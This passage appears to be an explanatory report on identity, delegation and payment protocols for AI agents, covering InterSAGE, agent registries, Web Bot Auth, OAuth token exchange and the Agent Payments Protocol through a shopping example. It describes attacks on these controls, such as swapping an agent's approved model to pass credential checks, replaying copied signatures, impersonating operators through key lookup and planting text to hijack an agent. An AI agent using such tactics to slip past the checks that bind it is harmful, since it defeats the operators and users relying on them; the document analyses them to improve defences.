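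To change keys, the kernel generates a new pair, and the registry revokes the old card and issues a replacement with the same developer, code, operator and context. The change ends any open sessions. The operator or a registry administrator can also revoke a card outright, and every card has an expiry date.

### Authority that can only shrink

The central rule of InterSAGE is that nobody can pass on more permissions than they received. For Ana's agent, this might work as follows:

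1. BuildCo declares that its code may use {search, read, fill, pay, email}.
2. AgentCo has no use for email and requests {search, read, fill, pay}.
3. The registry confirms that every requested permission is on BuildCo's list and signs AgentCo's list as S_max. If AgentCo had added "delete", the registry would have refused.
4. The agent contacts the shop's agent, whose own card allows {read, fill, pay, refund}. The kernels keep only what appears on both cards: {search, read, fill, pay} ∩ {read, fill, pay, refund} = {read, fill, pay}.
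5. The shop can narrow the list further with its own policy. Suppose an employee makes a mistake and the policy grants {read, fill, refund} to every visitor. The result is {read, fill, refund} ∩ {read, fill, pay} = {read, fill}.

The mistake in the last step stops Ana's agent from paying, but it doesn't let the agent issue itself refunds. In many systems, a single wrong setting can grant that power. The same rule covers sub-agents. If Ana's agent gave its price-comparing helper a card with {search, read}, the helper could never pay. A sub-agent's card also cannot outlast its parent's card or move to another customer account, and the kernel limits how long the chain can get.

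The rule can only be as strict as the declared list of permissions, and BuildCo has a reason to declare every permission a customer might want, since a short list could lose it sales. The permissions are also coarse. "Pay" has no amount attached, so Ana's 120-dollar limit would need separate evidence of her consent, which payment systems handle. And if kernels really keep only the permissions that appear on both cards, agents with different jobs may be unable to work together. For example, a size converter whose card lists only {convert} shares no permissions with Ana's agent, so their session would allow nothing.

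### Revoking a card and everything below it

To check a sub-agent's card, the other party's software follows the chain of cards up to the registry. If anyone has revoked a card in that chain, the check fails, so revoking the card of Ana's agent also stops the sub-agents that compare prices and fill in forms for it. Otherwise, an intruder who briefly controlled an agent could create sub-agents that kept working after the owner had shut the agent down.

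The harm from revoking a card depends on how an operator arranges its agents. Suppose AgentCo runs one coordinating agent that has issued cards to 20,000 others, one per customer. If an intruder takes over the coordinator, AgentCo must either leave the intruder's sub-agents running or cut off all 20,000 customers, some of them halfway through a purchase. Someone who stole an operator's login might also revoke the top card as sabotage. AgentCo could avoid this by getting each customer's agent its own card directly from the registry, but then it couldn't shut down all the agents with one revocation in an emergency.

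A routine key change may set off the same cascade, because it revokes the old card, and revoking a card invalidates every card below it. Zou and colleagues describe no exception, so changing a coordinator's key would apparently stop all 20,000 agents until each had a new card.

They also write that revoking a parent stops its descendants instantly, which holds only if everyone checks the registry at every contact. That would be slow, and the registry would learn which agents deal with one another, much as certificate authorities learned which sites people visited. Zou and colleagues suggest storing earlier answers and having the registry send revocation notices, but an agent that missed a notice would keep accepting a revoked card.

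### The code on the card and the code that runs

The registry checks the code hash once, when it issues the card. AgentCo could register BuildCo's approved code, collect the card, and then run different code. To prevent this, the kernel would have to compare the running code with the hash before it signed anything, and the paper doesn't specify such a check. As with app signing, the hash also doesn't cover a model that runs on another company's servers.

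In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated a network of organisations whose agents sent each other requests. In one attack, they secretly replaced an agent's approved model with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They made 75 attempts, using five agent models and five wordings of the request. Checks of the agent's key and certificate stopped none of them, because the swap changed neither. Adding a check of the agent's model, tools and system prompt stopped all 75.

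The zero is more informative than the 100% because the check and the agent ran inside the same program in the simulation, so the check always saw the true model. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released for real use, the report comes from the computer that runs the calling agent. They acknowledge that a compromised computer can send a false report. A dishonest operator could also send one.

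Hardware can make such a report harder to fake. In remote attestation, a trusted execution environment signs a hash of the code in its protected area. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the protection holds even against the machine's owner. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends the technique for this case, where an agent has valid credentials but a compromised model. But as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, the verifier has to know what code the hash stands for. If BuildCo keeps its code secret, the shop learns only that a particular program is running. An auditor could inspect the code and publish a finding tied to its hash, and a registry like InterSAGE's would be a natural place to look it up.

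InterSAGE can store the agent's private key in an ordinary protected file, in the operating system's keychain or, most securely, in a trusted execution environment. The trusted execution environment protects the key from theft, but it gives the shop no evidence about agent code that runs outside it.

### If someone steals the root key

Zou and colleagues assume that the registry is honest and its root key is safe. They put theft of the key outside the scope of the design and accept that a compromise of the registry would be "catastrophic".

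A thief with the registry's key could sign a card naming any developer, code and permissions. Zou and colleagues write that each of the four bindings has its own signature, which would limit the damage, but their formula includes only the registry's signature. If cards also included BuildCo's signature, and shops checked it against a key obtained elsewhere, the thief would need BuildCo's key as well.

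The design also lacks two protections that website certificates have. InterSAGE's registry signs cards with its root key, so that key has to be in constant use, whereas certificate authorities keep their root keys offline. InterSAGE also doesn't require a public log of cards, so BuildCo would have no list to check for false ones. If the root key were stolen, the registry would probably have to replace every card, as DigiNotar's customers had to replace their certificates.

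Zou and colleagues allow for several registries to share the work, but leave the rules by which registries would recognise one another to future research. Whether federation helps depends on those rules, because if any registry could vouch for any agent, each new registry would add another key that attackers would want to steal.

Nguyen and Husain use a safer rule, under which each organisation runs its own certificate authority and can vouch only for its own agents. In one of the attacks they tested, an authority certified another organisation's agent. The rule stopped every attempt, though 75% failed even without it because the receiving agent's model happened to refuse the request. In another attack, where a whole partner organisation had been compromised, cutting it off raised the share of attempts stopped from 37% to 93%.

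With this rule, a stolen key exposes only one organisation. But partners have to exchange public keys before their agents can deal with each other. Among eight organisations that takes at most 28 exchanges, and among 1,000 it could take 499,500. The arrangement could suit a group of universities or hospitals. A shop that sells to anyone's agent could hardly use it, and the shop would also have to trust what each operator says about its own code.

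### Hardware keys in the Drake draft

InterSAGE doesn't limit how many cards one party can hold, so one party could pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) aims to make extra identities expensive by tying them to physical devices. Like the ANS drafts, it is an individual submission to the IETF, last revised in October 2026.

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a permanent key that its manufacturer has certified. An agent on such a computer enrols with a registrar, a company that checks applications for the central registry:

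1. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's permanent key.
2. It encrypts a random value that only this chip can decrypt.
3. The chip uses the value to authenticate its replies while it creates a signing key for the agent. The replies prove that the signing key was made inside the chip.
4. The registrar hashes the chip's permanent public key and submits the hash to the registry, which checks whether another identity already uses that chip. If one does, the registrar rejects the application.

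Agents without such a chip can still enrol, at a lower tier:

| Tier | Where the agent's key is | Separate device for each identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A TPM in a physical computer | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or security token | Yes |
| Enclave | A secure area in a device's hardware | No |
| Virtual | A cloud provider's virtual TPM or key service | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

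A swindler who wants 1,000 sovereign identities needs 1,000 chips. This should discourage mass registration, but not fraud by someone who needs only three or four identities. The benefit is smaller for hosted agents. AgentCo probably rents virtual machines, which would put Ana's agent in the virtual tier. AgentCo could buy a security token to reach the portable tier, but then thousands of copies of the agent might share one identity.

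In Drake's design, unlike InterSAGE's, no registrar or authority can revoke an identity, and the identifier lasts forever. An agent can disable a lost device by signing with a backup device, but if the lost device was its only one, nobody can use that identity again. A chip also stays reserved after its computer is sold, so the buyer cannot use it for a new identity. These rules protect agents from a mistaken or coerced registry, but they also prevent anyone from shutting down a harmful agent's identity centrally, so each shop has to block it separately. At the top two tiers, a block should at least last, because a new identity requires a new device.

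Drake acknowledges several limits. A dishonest registrar could label software keys as hardware keys, and malware on the agent's computer could use the real hardware key without extracting it. Enrolment gives no evidence about the agent's software, model or behaviour. The scheme also needs a single worldwide registry, because with several registries, one chip could register in each. The registrar is still in beta, and Drake runs both it and the only two services listed as accepting its identities. The TPM procedure above has so far run only as a proof of concept on four chips.

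### BAID: a face and a proof of the running program

InterSAGE's card does not identify the agent's user or check the agent's code. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both gaps with a system called BAID. The agent's identifier combines a cryptographic fingerprint of its program, a hash of its configuration, the user's ID and a name. A blockchain contract, a small program on a public ledger, stores the identifier.

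The agent's program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that this program turned certain inputs into a certain output. Someone who steals the agent's key but runs different code cannot produce a valid proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that a zero-knowledge proof about a code file doesn't show that the agent at the other end is running that file. BAID largely avoids this problem because its proofs cover particular runs of the program.

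Lin and colleagues measured a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory. Each proof also confirms the one before it, so a shop has to check only the last:

| Step | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the user's face | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Match the configuration to the blockchain record | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn of the task | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
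| Second turn | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

The shop has very little work to do, but Ana would wait 162 seconds for three turns, during which the program itself ran for about 50 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues write that the proof stays the same size however long the session lasts, but in their measurements it grows by about 250 KB per step. If the waiting time and proof size kept growing at the same rates, a 20-turn shopping trip would take almost 14 minutes and end with a proof of about 5.5 MB. Better hardware would shorten the wait. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive and prefers trusted execution environments, and these figures support that view for ordinary shopping.

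Registration also costs money. Ethereum, a public blockchain, charges for computation in units called gas. On a test version of the network, registering a user took 390,325 gas and registering an agent took 507,763, compared with 21,000 for a simple payment.

The face check does not prove that anyone is in front of the camera. Software outside the proof turns the camera image into a list of 128 numbers, and the proof shows only that this list is close enough to the one stored in the agent's configuration. Lin and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the computer, and such an attacker could pass the check by submitting a copy of the stored list.

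BAID's proof usually doesn't cover the model either. When the agent calls a model over the internet, BAID proves that the reply came from a certain server, such as OpenAI's, and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't prove which model wrote the reply, so the provider could substitute a cheaper one without invalidating the proof. Otsuka and colleagues describe a separate method, SVIP, for attesting that a specific model produced a specific output, but BAID doesn't include it.

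## Web Bot Auth: signed requests to websites

Ana's agent also has to open ordinary web pages made for people, and the sites' owners may never have heard of A2A or ANS. For these visits, the IETF is developing Web Bot Auth, a protocol in which an agent signs its requests and the website checks the signatures. They need no earlier contact, and neither has to join a central registry. The working group's charter does not cover connections between agents.

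### Impostors in web traffic

DataDome, which sells bot protection, counted 7.9 billion requests from AI agents on its network in January and February 2026. According to DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report*, 16.4 million requests falsely claimed to come from Meta-ExternalAgent, which collects training data for Meta, and 7.9 million from ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of fakes, at nearly 2.4% in February. The data come from more than 400 companies, and DataDome doesn't explain how it decided which requests were fake.

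DataDome also sent requests from its own fake agent to 698,214 websites, using ChatGPT-User's user-agent string. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports that 79.7% of the sites let the request through and 17.8% stopped it. The sites could have detected the fake by checking its IP address against those OpenAI publishes for the real agent. But a site that admits everyone has no reason to check, so the test doesn't support DataDome's conclusion that nearly 80% of websites can't tell an AI agent from an impostor.

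Impostors are a bigger problem for sites that give well-known agents special treatment. In one case, DataDome found that scrapers had made hundreds of thousands of visits that appeared to come from ChatGPT users. One scraper opened 109 product pages in five seconds.

### One signed request

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and began accepting signed requests that July. The IETF's working group started in October. At its first meeting, members had "no clear view" of the scope, as one participant's slides paraphrased it, so progress was slow. The charter had the group submitting the main specification for approval in April 2026, but the group adopted its first draft, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, only on 1 September.

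Suppose AgentCo, which runs Ana's agent, controls agentco.example. It creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file called a key directory, at agentco.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. The agent then asks the shop for its page of running shoes. Its request includes three extra headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. With invented and shortened values, it looks like this:

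```
GET /running-shoes HTTP/1.1
Host: shoes.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agentco.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796464800;expires=1796464860;
    keyid="Kx7f...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mQ2v...:
```

- Signature-Agent gives the web address where the shop can find AgentCo's keys.
- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers. It also gives the times at which the signature starts and expires (in seconds since the start of 1970), an identifier for the key, and a tag that marks the signature as meant for Web Bot Auth.
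- Signature contains the signature itself.

Under the draft, a signature must cover the Signature-Agent entry and either the host, written "@authority", or the full web address. To make the signature, the agent's software follows an existing standard, HTTP Message Signatures. It writes each covered part on a line of its own, adds a line with the contents of Signature-Input, and signs the resulting text. The shop's software then does the following:

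1. It reads the three headers and checks that the signature has the right tag and has not expired.
2. It looks for AgentCo's keys in its own store. If it has none, it downloads the key directory over an encrypted connection, and the website certificate shows that the file came from agentco.example.
3. It picks the key whose hash matches the identifier in Signature-Input.
4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with that key.

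If someone had changed the host or the Signature-Agent entry in transit, the rebuilt text would differ and the check would fail. The shop stores the keys so it doesn't have to download them for each request.

The shop may also be unable to finish the check, for instance because AgentCo's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to record such a request as "unverified" rather than treat it as genuine or forged.

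### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of a request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Their protocol also doesn't identify users or cover delegation.

A scammer with a look-alike domain would therefore pass verification, as he would with ANS. If sites block him, he can move to a new domain. The draft does nothing to prevent this, because Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents.

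A genuine agent can also do harm. DataDome reports that attackers have used ChatGPT's systems to attack a website's database and Meta's crawler to search for security holes. A valid signature would have correctly identified where those requests came from, but it wouldn't have helped the website recognize them as attacks. Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for other companies' agents, overstated what signatures can do when it announced its support for the protocol. It wrote that it would be able to cryptographically "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. A signature could show that a request came through Browserbase, but a website would have to trust Browserbase about the agent's intentions.

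If AgentCo rents a browser from such a company, both can sign the same request, and the browser company's signature can cover AgentCo's. This gives the shop evidence that the browser passed on a request carrying AgentCo's signature, but not that AgentCo authorised the browser to act for it, or that Ana authorised either of them.

In November 2026, Cloudflare proposed a way to add the user, together with Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, a credential for proving that someone is human. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a human assistant with four clients. If a bank notices that one of them is using her to guess passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which also shuts out the other three. The proposal, Trusted Agent Delegation, has four levels:

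| Level | What the site can recognise | Whom it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent | Everyone who uses the agent |
| Session | One agent instance during one session | That session |
| Account | One user across sessions, through an identifier from the operator or a third party | That user |
| Unique | One person everywhere, for instance through a government ID or World ID | That person, even with a new account |

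Operators would also have to act when sites report abusive users, much as email providers act on reports of spam. The account level would probably be enough for most shops. The unique level could let sites compare their records about Ana. Tools for Humanity has a commercial interest in the use of that level because it supplies one of the credentials for it. So far this is only a framework, and Cloudflare has not named the members of the coalition that will take it to the IETF (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

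### Copied signatures

The signature in the example covers the shop's host but not the page or any content. Someone who sees the request, such as a technician with access to the shop's logs, can copy the three headers onto a different request to the same shop. Until the signature expires, that request will pass the check and seem to come from Ana's agent. Encryption hides the headers from most outsiders, but not from everyone who handles the traffic.

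An agent can limit the damage by signing more of the request:

| What the signature covers | Where a copy would still work |
|---|---|
| Host | Any request to the shop |
| Host and method | Any request of the same type, such as any page download |
| Host, method and path | The same page, with any search terms or form content |
| Method and full address | The same page and search terms, with any form content |
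| Method, full address and a hash of the content | An identical request |

The draft recommends that the signature cover more than the host but does not require it. It also lets the agent choose whether to include a hash of the request's content, since most automated requests only download pages and have no content to protect. An order has content, so AgentCo should include the hash when its agent buys something.

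Repeating an identical request can still do harm, because an order sent twice may buy two pairs of shoes. A short signature lifetime reduces this risk. The draft recommends at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. A shop can also require each signature to include a number the shop has not seen before. Or it can reject a request and ask for a new signature over a number it has just chosen, the same challenge-response that protected Ana's order earlier.

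Cloudflare doesn't check for repeated numbers. Such a check is hard to run on a large network because every data centre would have to consult and update the same record before accepting a request. A single shop could do it much more easily.

### Attacks on key lookup

Since a key's identifier is a hash of the key, a programmer might store keys under that identifier alone. Meunier and Major forbid this, because it would let an impostor pass as AgentCo:

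1. The impostor publishes his own key at crook.example.
2. He sends the shop a properly signed request that names crook.example. The shop downloads his key directory and stores the key.
3. He signs a second request with the same key but names agentco.example in Signature-Agent.
4. The shop finds the key in its store, verifies the signature and records the request as AgentCo's.

AgentCo cannot detect this or stop it by changing its keys, because the shop never downloads AgentCo's directory. The shop can prevent it by storing each key with the address it came from. The shop would then find no such key stored for agentco.example, download AgentCo's directory and see that the impostor's key isn't in it.

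If a thief steals AgentCo's real key, AgentCo has no way to revoke it. It can remove the key from its directory, but each shop will keep accepting the key until it next downloads the directory. The draft's sample directory lets shops keep a copy for one day. Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes limit the reuse of old signatures, but a thief with the key can make new ones. AgentCo would probably gain more by letting shops keep the directory for only an hour, though they would then have to download it more often.

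A shop must also keep its stored keys when it can't reach the directory, because an outage would otherwise cut off an honest operator everywhere. However, this rule seems to let a thief keep using a stolen key for longer by taking the directory offline.

The download creates another risk, since whoever sends a request chooses the address that the shop's server will contact. In an attack called server-side request forgery, an attacker could enter an address inside the shop's network, such as that of a stock database that outsiders can't reach. The attacker could also name a server that sends an enormous file or responds very slowly, which would tie up the shop's computers. Meunier and Major recommend that sites refuse internal addresses and limit the file size, the number of keys and the waiting time. They also prohibit sites from automatically following redirects, which could lead from a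 harmless public address to an internal one.

### Signature Agent Cards and registries

A key directory tells the shop nothing about how the agent behaves. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a file that does, the Signature Agent Card. An A2A Agent Card describes the services that an agent offers to others, whereas a Signature Agent Card describes the agent as a visitor. AgentCo's might include these fields:

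| Field | AgentCo's entry |
|---|---|
| client_name | AgentCo Shopper |
| contacts | An email address for complaints |
| jwks_uri | The address of its key directory |
| trigger | "fetcher", because a user starts each visit (the alternative, "crawler", is for agents that scan sites on their own) |
| rfc9309-compliance | The rules it obeys in robots.txt, the file in which a site tells bots where they may go |
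| rate-expectation | 2 requests a second on average, 10 at most |

Almost every field is optional, and the entries are AgentCo's own claims, though the shop can test some of them. If AgentCo states a limit of 10 requests a second and its agent sends 500, the shop has a good reason to block the agent and an address to complain to.

A registry in this design is a plain list of web addresses, each leading to a card. Anyone can publish a registry, for example on GitHub, and a shop can use several or keep its own. A registry's operator can also send subscribers a signed notice when it adds or removes an agent, so they don't have to wait for their next download to learn of the change.

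The draft sets no conditions for joining a list. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious parties may enter someone else's details, and recommend signing registries and key directories. Those signatures would show only who published a list or key, so the value of a listing depends on what the registry's operator checks. The draft, by employees of Cloudflare and Amazon, is also incomplete in places, including the format for request rates.

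### Who signs and who checks

Several large companies sign some of their agents' requests:

| Company | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent, which visits sites at users' request |
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT agent |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents |
| Meta | A small share of requests from Muse, its personal agent, and from a search crawler |

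Google considers its signing experimental. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses, DNS lookups and user-agent strings. Amazon signs with one key for the whole service, though Rijo reports that it plans separate keys for customers. For now, a shop can tell from the signature that Amazon's service sent a request, but not which company's agent was using the service.

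Meta has not announced its signatures. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura, a DataDome researcher, noticed them in traffic from about 12 October 2026. Segura says sites still need fingerprinting for the rest of Meta's requests.

Most sites probably won't check signatures themselves, because companies that already filter their traffic can do it for them. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and DataDome has added support for Meta's signatures. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a similar service that lets each customer allow, delay, challenge or block verified bots. Visa's own protocol for card payments by agents uses the same signatures.

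Signing remains voluntary, and some companies don't want sites to recognise their agents. Perplexity's Comet browser, for instance, identifies itself as ordinary Chrome. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes this as Amazon's core complaint against Perplexity.

### The dispute over gatekeepers

AgentCo can publish a key without anyone's permission, but a shop that has never heard of AgentCo learns little from its signature. Many shops will probably rely on a list kept by the company that filters their traffic. Critics fear that a few such companies will decide which agents may use the web.

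Cloudflare's list had more than 800 bots and agents by November 2026. To join, an operator must apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes bots that become inactive. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* describes this as quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. The traffic requirement seems hardest on newcomers, since a new agent can't build up traffic if sites block it until Cloudflare lists it. Cloudflare also plans to ask operators for evidence that they act against abusive users, which a large company can supply more easily than a volunteer.

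The IETF group has had the same argument. Nottingham reports a fear that a standard for authenticating bots could lead to a web where every bot has to authenticate, which would make new bots harder to introduce and push some markets towards centralisation. Some participants also object that sites could use finer controls against people who browse with accessibility tools or agents. Others think sites need more control given the amount of bot traffic, and Nottingham points out that some bots already have a lot of power over sites.

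The working group's *DRAFT Charter* stated that its architecture should not create new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The approved version, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, says the group should consider the burden on bots and sites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". This commitment is weaker, but both versions require the group to address effects on the web's openness.

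Supporters answer that anyone can publish keys and that small operators stand to gain, since their reputation would no longer depend on a rented IP address. Meunier and Major add that sites can't learn anything about a sender from an unsigned request, which may come from a person, an agent or someone with no interest in hiding. They think the draft gives sites no reason to treat such requests differently.

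Sites can still do so, and some advisers encourage it. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends checking the operator's signature on every consequential request, with the rule "No signature, no entry". He accepts that agents in a user's own browser may be impossible to detect, so he also recommends spending caps and fresh confirmation from the user. Cloudflare is less strict about agents that don't identify themselves. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, the company doesn't consider them inherently untrustworthy but expects them to "prove themselves more".

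If many sites adopted Loosemore's rule, signing would become compulsory in practice for cloud agents that do anything important. Sites could still accept any valid signature, but if they accepted only the operators on one company's list, that company would become a gatekeeper. The critics therefore have a stronger case against the lists than against the protocol. Open registries would help if sites used several of them, but control could still become concentrated, as it did when four organisations ended up with most of the power over the web's certificate authorities.

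Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose to stop sites from singling out individual bots at all. In their design, a site learns that a bot belongs to an approved group but not which member it is:

1. AgentCo's agent registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether it meets a published policy, such as belonging to a registered company. The anchor signs an endorsement.
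2. On its first visit to the shop, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has an endorsement from this anchor, without revealing which one.
3. The shop issues an anonymous credential that is good for a limited number of requests.
4. The agent uses the credential on later visits, and the shop can block it once it reaches the limit.

The proof in the second step includes a code tied to the shop's domain and the current period. If the agent tried to reuse the endorsement in that period to get a second credential, the shop would see the same code again.

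The shop could control its load this way, but it couldn't keep a list of banned bots or audit how a particular one behaves. An operator that can register easily could collect many endorsements and multiply its limit. Rescorla and Barnes would prefer bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest with few anchors. Those anchors could become gatekeepers themselves, although a bot refused by one could try another.

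Cloudflare is developing a related system, Private Access Control Tokens, with the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, sites that already know a visitor is human would issue anonymous tokens, which the visitor's browser could show to other sites. This anonymity suits an agent that is only comparing prices, but when Ana's agent places an order, the shop needs to know whose card to charge and whether she agreed to the purchase.

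## Card payments: proving which customer an agent buys for

Suppose Ana finds a 110-dollar charge for shoes on her card statement and tells her bank that she never ordered them. If the bank refunds her, either the bank or the shop loses the money, so both want evidence of what she agreed to. In online card payments, the shop usually bears the cost of fraud unless the bank confirmed Ana's identity during the purchase. American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges at 50 dollars, but a charge isn't unauthorised if whoever made it had actual or apparent authority from the cardholder. It is unclear how courts would apply this rule if Ana sent an agent to shop and it ignored her instructions.

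### Limited access with OAuth

Ana could give the agent her password for the shop, or let it work in a browser where she is already logged in. The shop's records could not then show whether she or the agent had placed an order, and the agent could do anything she can, such as changing the delivery address. To stop the agent, she would have to change her password or end the session.

OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, keeps the user and the software apart:

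1. AgentCo's software sends Ana to the shop's login page with a request for permission to place orders.
2. Ana logs in there and approves the request. AgentCo never sees her password.
3. The shop sends her browser back to AgentCo with a one-time code.
4. AgentCo exchanges the code for an access token, a credential that lets the agent place orders for a limited time.
5. The agent sends the token with each request. Ana can cancel it without changing her password.

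An order may pass through several services, each of which needs to know who is acting for whom. Token exchange, an addition to OAuth in the standard RFC 8693, handles this. AgentCo's software presents one token that represents Ana and another that represents the agent, and the shop's login server issues a new token that names both. Decoded, an invented example looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shoes.example",
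  "aud": "https://orders.shoes.example",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "act": {"sub": "https://agentco.example/shopper"},
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "exp": 1796465700
}
```

The "sub" line names Ana, and the "act" line names the agent acting for her. The other lines give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the permission and the expiry time. RFC 8693 also allows a token without the "act" line. It calls this impersonation because the service can't tell the agent from Ana. If the agent passes the task to a sub-agent, the "act" line can name the sub-agent and contain a second "act" line naming the first agent. Services must base their decisions on Ana and the current agent, and treat earlier agents only as history.

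This token has two weaknesses as evidence. The permission "orders:create" doesn't include a price, although another OAuth extension can add one. The shop's own server issued the token, so in a dispute Ana's bank would have only the shop's word that she approved anything.

### Delegation that other services can check

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect so that a user's grant of authority to an agent can be checked more widely. One token identifies the user and another describes the agent. A delegation token refers to both and states what the agent may do. Because a model can misinterpret instructions in ordinary language, the proposal also uses software to translate them into structured permissions that the user can review.

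*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a similar scheme for booking a holiday. The user gives a coordinating agent a signed token with a budget of $5,000. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token for holding seats worth up to $1,500. It waits until the user has approved the whole plan, then revokes these tokens and issues new ones that allow exact payments. Each service checks that no token in the chain grants more than the one above it, the same rule as in InterSAGE.

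That check works for permissions but not for total spending. If the coordinator gave five agents $1,500 each, every chain would pass, but together the agents could spend $7,500, so someone has to keep a running total. Services also have to contact someone to find out whether a user has revoked a token, which adds a delay that Subramanian and Sengupta consider acceptable in most cases.

### Ana's purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

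Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 companies supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. The current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, working groups of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, will standardise the protocol further.

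AP2 uses mandates, signed statements of what an agent may do. The Checkout Mandate covers what Ana is buying and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the money, including a credential provider (such as a digital wallet that holds Ana's card details) and the shop's payment processor. Ana approves the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run without a language model so that attackers cannot take control of it with text hidden on a web page.

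If Ana is present, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the checkout: one pair of running shoes for 110 dollars.
2. The agent asks Ana's wallet for her payment methods and picks a card.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface. Each contains the same hash of the shop's signed checkout.
4. The trusted surface shows Ana the shoes, the price and the card. She approves with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
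5. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase. It may share the mandate with the card network as part of this step.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed.
7. The shop's processor checks the Payment Mandate and takes the payment. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

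A thief who stole the Payment Mandate could not use it to buy a television, because the checkout for the television would have a different hash. The card network receives the names of the shop and the card, and the amount, but only a hash in place of the description of the shoes.

### When Ana is away

Suppose the shoes are sold out, and Ana asks the agent to buy them when they return. There is no final order for her to approve, so she signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions:

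| Ana's condition | What the mandates contain | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, in either of two models | Quantity 1 and two acceptable product codes | The shop |
| Only from three shops she knows | A list of merchants who may sell and be paid | The shop, the wallet and the network |
| At most 120 dollars | A maximum of 12,000 cents, in US dollars | The wallet and the network |
| Only her agent may use the mandates | The agent's public key | All three |

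When the shoes are back in stock, the agent drafts "closed" mandates for the actual order, signs them with its own private key, and sends them with Ana's open ones. AP2 takes this chain of signatures from a separate draft on the IETF's site, in which the holder of one credential uses it to create another. The price, 11,000 cents, is below the maximum, so the payment goes through. The 300-dollar boots, which would have passed a check of the operator's signature, now fail on both price and product code. If the shop can't tell whether an order meets Ana's conditions, it can return an error that brings her back to approve the order herself.

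But the limit applies to each payment separately. If a faulty agent signed two orders for 110 dollars at the same moment, both would be within the limit and Ana would pay 220 dollars. AP2 prohibits the agent's software from signing a second order until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Wallets, networks and processors may also reject the second order, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

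Developers could also set the wrong spending limit by confusing cents with dollars. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50. A developer who followed the example and wrote 120.00 to mean $120 would probably set a limit of $1.20, which would only block the purchase. A separate budget field for repeated purchases appears to use dollars, so a developer who wrote 12000 there to mean $120 could let the agent spend $12,000.

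### Who signs for Ana

AP2 allows two ways to produce the user's signature, and they give the bank quite different evidence. One uses a user credential, which Ana has already received from an outside issuer that the verifier trusts, such as a bank. Her phone signs the mandate with the credential's key, so AgentCo can't make a mandate without her phone.

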